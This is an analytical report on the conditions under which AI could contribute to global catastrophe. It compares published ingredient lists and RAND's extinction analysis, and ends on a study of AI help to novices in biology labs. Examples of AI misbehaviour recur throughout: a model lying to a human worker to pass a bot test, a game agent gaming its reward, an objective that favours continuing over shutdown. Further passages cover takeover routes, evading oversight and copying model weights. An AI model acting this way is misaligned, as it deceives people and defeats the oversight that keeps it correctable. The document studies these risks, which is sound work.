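# The conditions under which AI could contribute to a global catastrophe

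## What counts as a global catastrophe, and what an ingredient is

A global catastrophe is worldwide harm to a large share of humanity. Asteroid strikes, nuclear war and pandemics are familiar possible causes. The academic study of the worst cases goes back to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord listed artificial intelligence (AI) among the main threats, alongside nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

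AI is unusual on that list because, unlike an asteroid, it can do damage only through something else, such as a weapon, a network or a person who follows its advice. People who worry about AI have therefore had to say what else would need to be in place. The conditions they name most often are access to destructive means, concentrated power, control over information, military use and weak control of AI systems. In this report, an ingredient is any condition that at least one author believes is needed for a catastrophe involving AI, or contributes to one.

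At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents. A person sets a task, and the system carries it out over many steps, using tools and accounts with little human direction. These systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

### Four outcomes

Forecasters usually define a catastrophe by its death count because they want a criterion they can check. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, calls an event a catastrophe if at least 10% of humanity dies within five years. Today that means more than 800 million people, at least 40 times the death toll of COVID-19. Philosophers often use a broader definition. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the main arguments, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) also count "threats to human existence, autonomy or potential" as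 catastrophic risks. Their definition would include a world in which everybody lost their autonomy but nobody died, which a death count would miss.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is weak evidence for the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) base their analysis in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* on this point. They ask for separate arguments for how the trouble starts, how it spreads, why the barriers fail, and why nobody recovers afterwards.

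Mass death requires a means of killing that spreads or multiplies, and a failure to stop it in time. It does not have to reach everyone. Diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed up to 90% of the people there (80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*), but the peoples of the Americas still exist. An AI system could contribute by helping a small group release something comparable.

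A collapse of civilisation is a large and lasting loss of the institutions, technology and organisation that keep global society running, and it can begin without any weapon. Suppose power grids, payment networks and ports in most countries came to depend on a few shared AI models, and those models failed together because of a common fault. Few people might die on the first day, and the outcome would depend on whether people could repair the systems. Two disasters with the same death toll can lead to very different futures if only one destroys the knowledge and coordination needed to rebuild. Even a collapse that lasts for centuries may be recoverable, so anyone who calls one permanent has to explain why the survivors would never rebuild.

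Extinction means that no human beings remain, which is much harder to cause than it first appears. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment about a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population. With today's population, that war would leave more than 80 million people alive in scattered places, some of them depending very little on modern infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a process that could wreck global institutions would still need some additional mechanism to kill the rest. An extinction scenario therefore has to include something that continues after the first disaster, such as a second cause of death or an AI system that keeps blocking recovery after the governments that might have stopped it are gone.

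Permanent disempowerment can happen without a disaster. People survive, possibly in comfort, but permanently lose any real say over how the world develops. For example, ministries, courts and companies might hand decisions to AI systems because the systems decide faster and better. Each handover might be reasonable, but decades later nobody can overrule the systems, replace them or do the work without them, even though officials still sign the papers. People constantly delegate decisions while keeping the power to change their minds, so delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only when every realistic way to reverse it is gone.

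An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term prospects. Extinction and permanent disempowerment both qualify, while a collapse does so only if it is irreversible and takes most of those prospects with it. Sienicki and Sienicki write the relation to ordinary catastrophe as a sum. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E an existential outcome, and Q the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once C has happened. Then:

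P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers routes to catastrophe that involve no visible disaster along the way, such as gradual disempowerment. Anyone who leaves these routes out is assuming the term is zero, usually without noticing.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives rough numbers for part of the first term, from a 2022 tournament that asked separately about catastrophe and extinction from all causes. The median expert put catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and extinction at 6%. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate short-range predictions, put them at 9% and 1%. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure suggests that a catastrophe would have about a 30% chance of ending in extinction according to the experts, and about 11% according to the superforecasters. Both groups evidently thought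 that most catastrophes would leave survivors. These estimates are crude, because the two medians need not come from the same person and nobody has a track record on questions about the year 2100.

### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structural harm

The same outcome can also start in different ways. In 2019 analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this pair left out a great deal. Their addition was structure. Six years later a Google DeepMind team, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, worked with four headings, which have become a convenient vocabulary:

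- **Misuse** is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a hacker uses one to attack critical infrastructure.
- **An accident** is harm that an AI system causes by mistake, as when an agent that runs a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
- **Misalignment** is an AI system's pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend, as when a system that earned points in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect them and never won the race.
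- **Structural harm** arises from the way AI changes the incentives and surroundings in which people and organisations act, so that better behaviour by any one of them would not have prevented it.

Structural harm is the hardest of these to picture. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 as an example. European mobilisation plans relied on interlocking train timetables, which pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing decisions. On one prominent reading, this helped cause a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Nobody had misused the railways, and the trains ran as their designers intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

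A single event can fall under more than one of these headings. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, and an oversensitive brake would have made the car look bad beside its competitors. The crash looks like an accident, but the pressures within the company also make it look like structural harm. Shah and colleagues expect such mixtures in more serious cases too, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) out of the developer's control.

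*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups AI risks into three broader categories, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Possible loss of control falls under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. This grouping is reasonable for a survey, but it puts a system that fails at its task in the same category as one that succeeds at the wrong task, and the two need different remedies.

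### Necessary, sufficient and contributing conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and a condition or set of conditions is sufficient if its presence guarantees the outcome. Most causes are neither, but much of the dispute over what AI would "need" to cause a catastrophe assumes that each ingredient must be one or the other.

The standard account of why comes from J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965), which begins with a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have set the same house alight. It was not sufficient either, since the fire would not have happened if there had been nothing flammable nearby or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot. On Mackie's account, the experts mean that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions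 that were sufficient together but would not have been sufficient without it, although other sets could also have burned the house down.

In symbols, let A be the short circuit, B the flammable material and C a well-placed sprinkler. Then the house catches fire if and only if:

(A and B and not-C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I) or …

Each bracket is sufficient for a fire, but would not be if any item were removed. No single bracket is necessary, because another can also produce a fire. Mackie calls an item like A an "inus condition", from the initials of "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives examples of other brackets. One contains an arsonist and petrol, and another contains a burning tree that falls on the house. Oxygen appears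 in both the short-circuit bracket and the arsonist bracket. If it appeared in every bracket, it would be necessary for any fire, which Mackie's definition allows.

If a short circuit starts a house fire that a sprinkler would have put out, the missing sprinkler deserves as much attention as the short circuit. In the case of AI, the sprinkler corresponds to a safeguard, meaning any technical or institutional barrier that can stop a harmful sequence before it is complete. A route to catastrophe (one particular sequence of causes) includes the absence or failure of the safeguards that would have blocked it. Engineers' fault trees use much the same structure, joining the causes within a route with "and" and the alternative routes with "or".

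Mackie also noticed that the answer to "what caused this?" depends on what the speaker takes for granted, which he called the causal field. A virus causes influenza in human beings, but it doesn't explain why only some people fall ill in places where the virus is present, because that question takes its presence for granted. Two authors can therefore agree about how a catastrophe would happen and still name different ingredients, because one lists highly capable AI while the other assumes it and lists only what would have to be added.

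The ingredients of a catastrophe depend on the route to it. A misuse route to mass death might need a group that wants to kill, an AI system that gives it real help, the equipment and materials to act on that help, and no safeguard that catches the group in time. A misalignment route needs no malicious person. It needs an agent with unintended aims, enough access to affect the world (permissions, tools, physical equipment), and people who cannot restrain it or switch it off. The slow route to disempowerment needs deep dependence on AI and the loss of any way to reverse it. An ingredient can therefore be necessary for one route and irrelevant to another, as laboratory materials are for the misuse route and slow disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that their conditions for a dangerous autonomous system are not a universal checklist, since a system with very little autonomy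 could still assist a harmful user.

Removing an ingredient from one route to catastrophe may supply an ingredient to another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI, meaning making it pursue the goals people give it, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what it is told is less likely to cause harm by pursuing goals of its own, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to kill people. The paper argues that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

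Mackie's account has two known faults that matter for AI. The first is that it can classify two effects of a common cause as cause and effect. When factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, workers in London also go home, and on a strict reading of the formula the hooters are a cause of the Londoners' leaving. Mackie saw this problem but never solved it to his own satisfaction. Similarly, two ingredients that grow together may both be effects of some third thing, such as competition between companies, in which case suppressing one would not affect the other. The second fault is that the formula covers only sets of conditions that guarantee an effect. It works well in hindsight, and lawyers use a descendant of it to decide which event caused an injury. But nobody can list in advance the conditions that would make a catastrophe certain, only conditions that would make it more likely.

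Ord introduced the notion of a risk factor, which is something that makes a catastrophe more likely, or harder to withstand, without being one itself. The usual example is war between great powers. Such a war might end without threatening humanity's survival, but it could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to pay for the invention of worse ones. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI can be a risk factor without any leap in its abilities, for instance if a sense of an AI arms race makes governments less willing to cooperate.

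We measure a risk factor by asking how much the total risk would fall without it, much as a public health researcher asks how much less illness there would be if nobody smoked. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord estimated the total existential risk this century at one in six, with more than one percentage point of that depending on great-power war. These estimates are one philosopher's judgements and may change. Ord has since written that the chance of a nuclear war breaking out has risen.

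An ingredient may be a necessary part of some route to catastrophe or only a risk factor. Removing a necessary part closes that route completely but may leave every other route open. Great-power war is a risk factor. It need not be a necessary part of any route, but it makes the necessary parts of many routes more likely and weakens safeguards that several routes share. Preventing it would not be certain to close any route, but it would make many of them less likely at once.

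## The lists of ingredients that have been proposed

Authors have drawn up lists of ingredients for several purposes. The futurist David Wood wrote *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (2023) to answer critics who, he complained, dismissed the danger by refuting assumptions it never rested on. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, wanted a standard for checking language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one disaster, in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. A team at RAND, an American research institute, asked what an AI would need to wipe out humankind, and the team's lead author gave the answer in *Scientific American*. The most recent list,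 by Sienicki and Sienicki, concerns AI systems that act largely on their own.

| Author | Date | Outcome addressed | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | 2016 | Catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI | Six conditions that must all hold, among them that self-improvement to superintelligence is possible, that people build an AI capable of it, that their attempts to make its goals safe fail, and that it does not make its own goals safe |
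| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from any source | No set of conditions; present-day AI acts as a risk factor that can magnify other dangers |
| Wood | 2023 | Global catastrophe caused by software | Influence on the world; access to physical means of harm; behaviour that people may fail to understand or anticipate; foresight of human countermeasures; enough speed or stealth to escape shutdown |
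| Baum | 2024 | AI takeover of the world, followed by catastrophe | Intelligence amplification; strategising; social manipulation; hacking; technology research; economic productivity; dangerous goals |
| RAND, in Scientific American | 2025 | Human extinction | The aim of causing extinction; control of key physical systems; the ability to win human help and stay hidden; the ability to carry on without people |
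| Sienicki and Sienicki | 2026 | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, through an autonomous AI | Capability; autonomy; access; persistence; strategic competence; weak safeguards |

### Wood's minimum conditions

Wood deliberately writes about "software" because critics can dispute whether a system is intelligent, but nobody disputes that software exists or that it does damage when it has bugs or is hacked. For the same reason, Wood leaves out several assumptions that critics often attack, including ever-faster chips, a sudden leap in ability, and sentience.

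Software can influence the world indirectly by putting psychological pressure on people, and Wood points out that people already make life-changing decisions after talking to chatbots. To cause a catastrophe, software would also need access to something physical that can seriously harm humans. Stuxnet, a computer worm, had both influence and physical access when it made centrifuges in Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities speed up until they destroyed themselves. So did WannaCry, a malicious program that disabled hospital equipment around the world in 2017.

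The rest of Wood's list explains why people would fail to stop the damage. They cannot prepare for behaviour they do not expect. If the software can also predict how they will respond, it can block that response, and if it works quickly or quietly enough, the harm is done before anybody switches it off. Wood has less evidence for this part. Stuxnet and WannaCry fell far short of a global catastrophe, and any foresight behind them came from the people who wrote them.

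Wood then argues that critics who dismiss the risk must prove at least one of four claims about all such software: that it will have utterly reliable failsafes, that it will stay within human understanding, that it will never model people well enough to foresee their countermeasures, or that it will choose to spare people whatever its other goals. This standard is demanding because a claim fails if even one system is an exception. A critic who thinks that nearly all systems will stay under control, and that the exceptions will do limited harm, has a decent reason to worry less but hasn't proved any of the four claims. Wood's argument can establish that a catastrophe is possible, but it gives no probability.

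The list also leaves out what the software is trying to do. A system could meet all five conditions and never hurt anybody, for instance because it chose to spare people. Wood does discuss the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover objective moral truths and act on them. He replies that the system might ignore these truths, as many people do, or that the truths might require only a small sample of humanity to survive, in a kind of zoo.

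### Baum's takeover characteristics

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, defines a takeover catastrophe as an event in which AI systems gain control of the world and then use it in a way that proves catastrophic. People can no longer shut the systems down or decide their own fate. One system might do this quickly, or people might gradually entrust the economy to many connected systems until those systems no longer need them. Baum lists seven characteristics that could matter:

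- **Intelligence amplification** is a system's raising its own cognitive ability, for instance by taking more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code. It could put one system far ahead of everybody else.
- **Strategising** is planning towards distant goals against intelligent opposition, which requires some knowledge of what the other side can do.
- **Social manipulation** is getting people and institutions to help, knowingly or not. The targets could include the staff whose job is to prevent a takeover.
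- **Hacking** would let a system escape its developers' restrictions, seize computing power and collect information about people.
- **Technology research** could produce new surveillance or military tools for use against humans.
- **Economic productivity** could earn money to buy resources, or automate the economy so completely that it can run without people.
- **Dangerous goals** are goals whose pursuit would lead to a takeover and then to catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is only a by-product.

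Everything except dangerous goals comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which proposed these abilities as what a single system would need for a rapid takeover. Baum combines them in a simple formula:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. P_T is the probability that a system could take over, given its levels of the six abilities (C1 to C6), and P_K is the probability that catastrophe follows if it could, given its goals (C7). P_K is conditional on the ability to take over, so Baum can multiply the two without assuming that they are independent. Baum gives no numbers and does not specify how the six abilities combine, since they can strengthen one another. For example, income can pay for research, and manipulating an employee can make hacking easier. Baum does not claim that the seven are necessary or sufficient, and keeps the descriptions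 short on purpose because a precise recipe might help somebody build a dangerous system.

In 2024 Baum judged that language models fell well short. They did worst at strategising. For example, when researchers asked GPT-4, then a leading model, for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, it offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Models seemed better at social manipulation. One had persuaded a human worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots by claiming that it had a vision impairment, and more advanced models did better in a game that required a player to kill the others without being found out. In hacking and research, Baum saw people using models as tools rather than models acting on their own. Models had improved themselves only in narrow areas, such as by writing a million programming problems and training on the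 solutions. Baum said it would be a much bigger concern if language models were doing most of the leading research on language models.

Baum concluded that the models of 2024 had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. The probability was above zero because the models might have undiscovered abilities, or might be hiding some, and because nobody knows for certain what a takeover requires.

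Much of that comparison is now out of date. AI agents now finish day-long software tasks, which require planning over many steps. They also do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so the development that Baum said would be a much bigger concern has partly arrived. Sienicki and Sienicki cite AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that improved algorithms and computing infrastructure, including components used to train AI. Baum also cited a forecast that high-quality training text would run out by 2026, but the models have kept improving.

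The evidence about goals has changed less than the evidence about ability. Finishing a long assigned task is different from pursuing a plan against people who are trying to stop it. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi found no sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or intractable lethal misalignment in the previous three years. The finding about self-improvement is the most out of date. Even so, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish AI that helps with AI research from a process that keeps improving itself with little human direction, and they regard only the first as established. Baum wanted people to watch for the seven characteristics as warning signs that could trigger a halt in development. By that standard, the reassuring 2024 verdict does not apply to today's models.

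### Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions and the control gap

A system can excel at mathematics and still have little influence beyond its immediate users, so Sienicki and Sienicki ask how ability turns into action. They define capability as skill at something that matters in a particular setting, and a narrow skill may be enough if it feeds into a critical decision. Autonomy is the freedom to choose and carry out steps without approval for each one. An autonomous system is not necessarily reliable, since a company can give wide freedom to a system that uses it badly.

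Access includes every way a system can affect the world. An agent that can only read a database cannot change the records, but somebody may still act on what it reports. Persistence means that a process continues over time, through memory, scheduled runs or an institution's dependence on it, so its effects can accumulate. This does not require the system to want to survive. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to adapt when a plan fails. The list ends with weak safeguards because the other conditions describe only what a system could do if nothing stopped it.

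For a misaligned system that acts on its own, the paper combines these conditions in a schematic score:

ρ = f(C, A, X, P, S, M, W)

The letters stand, in order, for capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, misalignment and weakness of safeguards. The score for deliberate misuse omits autonomy, persistence and strategic competence, because a system can strengthen a harmful user without doing much on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki leave f unspecified. They reject simply multiplying the factors because any factor of zero would make the score zero, yet a system with no persistence might still do great harm through a single brief action with lasting effects.

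They also describe a "capability–control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences. C_control(t) stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. The gap between them widens if capability grows faster than control, even without a sudden leap in AI.

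Sienicki and Sienicki refuse to put a number on the gap because subtraction makes sense only between quantities in the same units, and nobody has a unit that measures both a model's skill at finding software flaws and a regulator's ability to respond. Scoring each from 0 to 1 would not help, since the scores would still measure different things. The choice of scales and weights would also affect how large the gap looked and how fast it seemed to grow. A single score could also hide a serious weakness. If a company tripled the number of people who check its agent's code but forgot that the agent can also send payments, its overall control score would go up while the payments remained unguarded.

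Even a sound measurement of the gap would not measure danger, because the gap can widen while the safeguards are still more than adequate, or stay constant at a level that was unsafe from the start. The paper recommends estimating narrower quantities instead, such as the probability that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and the probability that their intervention then works. This seems right, but without a common measure, the gap cannot be used to test the frequent claim that AI is outrunning our ability to control it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this, and treat their inequality as a consequence of the notation rather than as evidence about the world.

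### Which items are really necessary

An AI system could contribute to a global catastrophe without intending harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events that kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, meant to kill. Of its five categories, one covers killing intended by an AI, three cover killing intended by states, institutions or individuals, and one covers killing that nobody intended. The paper illustrates the last category with a machine economy in which solar panels are a more profitable use of farmland than food, until most people starve. This scenario is coherent, which is enough to show that intent is not logically necessary, but it is not evidence that such an economy is likely.

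RAND's report appears to contradict this. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, it concludes that extinction would be implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". But the report studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. After a disaster of that kind, someone would have to keep killing survivors until none were left, which is hard to imagine happening by accident. A slow loss of farmland could continue without anyone directing it. The "actor" in RAND's conclusion could also be a person.

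An ordinary goal can also bring a system into conflict with people. Suppose a system's objective gives more credit for finishing a task than for obeying an order to stop. Whenever the value V it assigns to continuing is higher than the value it assigns to stopping, V(continue) > V(stop), the objective favours continuing, even if the system has no hatred of people. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this proves little, because training may not have produced a system that maximises its objective, and a system that does may have no way to interfere with its own shutdown.

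Whether autonomy is necessary depends on what counts as the catastrophe. Baum discounted the use of language models in cyberattacks because people were directing them, and a takeover means that AI systems escape human direction. If the concern is mass death, a person who uses an AI to attack hospitals or power grids is already a large part of the problem, since human direction doesn't make the attack less harmful to its victims.

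Barrett and Baum treat superintelligence as necessary, but only because their fault tree is about superintelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent or even reaching human level. *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* argues similarly that an AI that surpassed humans in every respect would probably be uncontrollable, but that a less capable one might be too. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a specialised or widely deployed system can be dangerous, for instance when many organisations rely on one model and it makes the same error everywhere. They add that this does not show that a moderately capable system could cause an existential catastrophe.

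Whether an AI would need to foresee human countermeasures is harder to settle. Nikos Helios, commenting on Wood's post, doubted that this was essential, because an AI might launch fifty plans at once and people might lose if they failed to stop even one or two. If each plan had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. But the plans would not be independent, because a defence that stopped one would often stop others like it, and the first failures would warn people about the rest. To think of fifty plans with any chance of success, the AI would also need some idea of how people defend themselves.

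Helios is still right about some catastrophes, since a large enough error could do its damage without any planning against human opposition, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Baum finds it difficult to imagine a takeover without significant strategising. These positions are compatible, because an AI may need to succeed only once to destroy something but would have to keep overcoming human opposition to rule the world.

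The lists differ mostly because they describe different outcomes or different routes to them, so two lists with different items may not contradict each other. RAND's list requires AI to be able to keep operating without people, because causing extinction would take further action after society collapses. Wood doesn't require this, because a global catastrophe can end with billions of people still alive. Baum includes economic productivity because automation is one way for AI to take over gradually. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen need no list of abilities, because in their account AI only has to make some other danger worse. There are also disagreements about facts. In 2024 Baum suspected that deep learning, the method behind language models, had fundamental limits, while others expected larger models to overcome them.

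### Means, motive and missing safeguards

The ingredients are easier to understand when grouped by the role they play. Some are means, which let an AI system or its user do the damage. Others are motives in a broad sense, which includes anything that directs the means towards harm, from a person's malice to a badly chosen goal. The rest are missing safeguards. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity could survive, which fit much the same division. Scientific obstacles or a ban on research could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, which would remove the means. Powerful systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity, which would remove the motive. Or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, which would mean the safeguards worked.

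Sorted this way, the lists are lopsided. Baum's has six means and one motive, but no separate entry for safeguards. Wood's has means and missing safeguards but no motive. Sienicki and Sienicki list five means and one missing safeguard, and bring in misalignment only when they write down the score. RAND's list starts with a motive and continues with means. Anyone who treated one of these lists as complete would overlook a whole class of remedies. Someone relying on Baum's list, for example, might consider limiting AI systems' capabilities and goals but not repairing the computers they might break into.

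Means and missing safeguards are also hard to separate. An AI's ability to hack a hospital and the hospital's poor security are largely the same fact, since a skill that breaks into one network may be useless against a better one. Anyone who combined Baum's list with Sienicki and Sienicki's and added up the items would count that fact twice. Access also fits both categories, because it is a means for an AI system but usually exists because somebody granted a permission or left something unguarded. Wood, RAND, and Sienicki and Sienicki all include access, and two items on Baum's list, hacking and technology research, are ways of getting it.

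## Access to the means of mass killing

Killing people on a global scale requires a physical means, such as a weapon, a disease or a change in the atmosphere. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, examines such means case by case. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explained in Scientific American that his team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. He believed the hypothesis because he thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and spread out to wipe out.

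The RAND team counted only the death of every human being, so the collapse of society did not qualify. It examined whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to. It then worked out how an AI might exploit each of three dangers that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change). Vermeer doubted that forecasts of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, which often fall between 0 and 10%, were much use to policymakers, and the RAND method does not rely on them. Its main merit is that anyone can check the quantities it uses, such as a number of warheads or a mass of gas, which is not possible with a forecast for 2100.

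### Warheads, pathogens and gases

RAND concluded that if an AI somehow launched all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads that nine countries hold, the result would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild the species. People live too far apart for the explosions to hit everyone. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

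Disease looked more dangerous. A pathogen that infected all eight billion people and killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000 alive, and RAND thought that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease that reached everyone would have to kill about 99.99994% of them. RAND nevertheless judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality. Reaching everyone would be harder, because communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. By then, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly have shut down, according to the passages that The Sociable quotes from the report. RAND could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, and did not rule it out.

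*Extinction of the human species*, an academic paper on the possible causes, sets similarly demanding conditions for extinction. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

Vermeer's team judged that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how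 AI would help bring it about.

The hypothesis came closest to failing in the case where AI had the least obvious role. Secrecy would be a serious problem in that case, because to make 300 megatons of gas in ten years, an AI would need factories producing more than 80,000 tonnes a day, without anyone noticing the factories or the change in the air.

RAND mostly judged the three dangers separately, but acknowledged that a capable enemy might combine them. A disease would not need to be 99% lethal if nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres followed it. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The separate judgements therefore somewhat understate the risk.

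The team concluded from the three cases that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would need to have extinction as its aim, because each scenario involves a long series of deliberate steps. It would need control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would need to win human help and keep its actions hidden for long enough. It would also need to keep operating without people after society had collapsed. Vermeer holds that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. Vermeer recommends instead reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research.

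### An AI that takes control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies and publicises such risks, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had not explained why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. The objection is fair, because showing that some scenarios fail, however many, does not prove that all of them would.

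Its main objection was that RAND had calculated the wrong number. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want, because they only have to make resistance look pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender, or about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had gained control of the world in this way could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter defending the argument under the post wrote that the AI would have billions of years to do this.

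An AI that already ruled and had unlimited time would avoid most of the difficulties in RAND's scenarios. RAND's AI has to work in secret and then reach isolated communities before its own power supply fails. A ruling AI would have nobody to hide from and could stop communities from isolating themselves. It would already control the key physical systems, and it could have people build the machines that would later replace them. It might not even need to aim at extinction. If it let farmland go to other uses, as in Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy, people could starve because they had no power to stop it. RAND's claim that none of its scenarios could happen by accident therefore holds only while people can still respond.

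The reply does much less to show that an AI could take control in the first place. Rotterdam is a weak precedent because an invading army backed the bombers. The Dutch surrendered to people who could occupy the country, and most Dutch people could expect to survive the occupation, which outside armies ended five years later. An AI would need a substitute for the invading army. The Observatory suggests that it might manipulate the media until nobody wanted to resist, or steal money from banks and hire people to do its work. The Observatory admits that this is speculative and that calculation could hardly prove or disprove it. One commenter asked for a concrete strategy, but the post does not offer one.

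The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some recent AI agents have nonetheless acted autonomously and maliciously.

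RAND's argument gives good reasons to think that an AI would have difficulty killing everyone with these three methods while people were still in charge and fighting back. This answers a narrower question than the one in Vermeer's headline, "Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?" If an AI could take control first, the number of warheads would matter very little, and the probability of extinction would depend mainly on the probability of a takeover and on the AI's goals afterwards.

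### When the bar is a tenth of humanity

Forecasters usually define a global catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Most of RAND's reassurance about extinction doesn't apply to such an event, because it depends on some people surviving, and a global catastrophe can leave more than seven billion survivors.

A disease that infected half the world and killed one in five of those infected would kill a tenth of humanity, enough to cross the threshold with a fatality rate far below 99.99%. A nuclear war that used most of the world's warheads might well cross it too. The potent greenhouse gases would kill by slow heating, which could easily take longer than five years, so this scenario might end in extinction without meeting the forecasters' definition of a catastrophe.

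RAND's requirement that an AI be able to carry on without people no longer applies, because nobody has to hunt down the survivors. Extinction need not be the aim either. A group might want to kill many people without wanting to kill everyone, or a laboratory might release something by accident. Secrecy matters only until the release or launch, since discovery afterwards does not undo it. An AI also does not need to trick anyone into helping if its user wants to do harm. In a passage that the Observatory quotes, RAND considered it plausible that "a variety of human actors" could in future carry out an attack with a novel pathogen.

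The one remaining requirement is physical, because a would-be mass killer still has to obtain a weapon that works. Researchers can partly determine by experiment how much AI helps with that.

### How far AI helps with biological weapons

Language models do very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus not known to cause disease.

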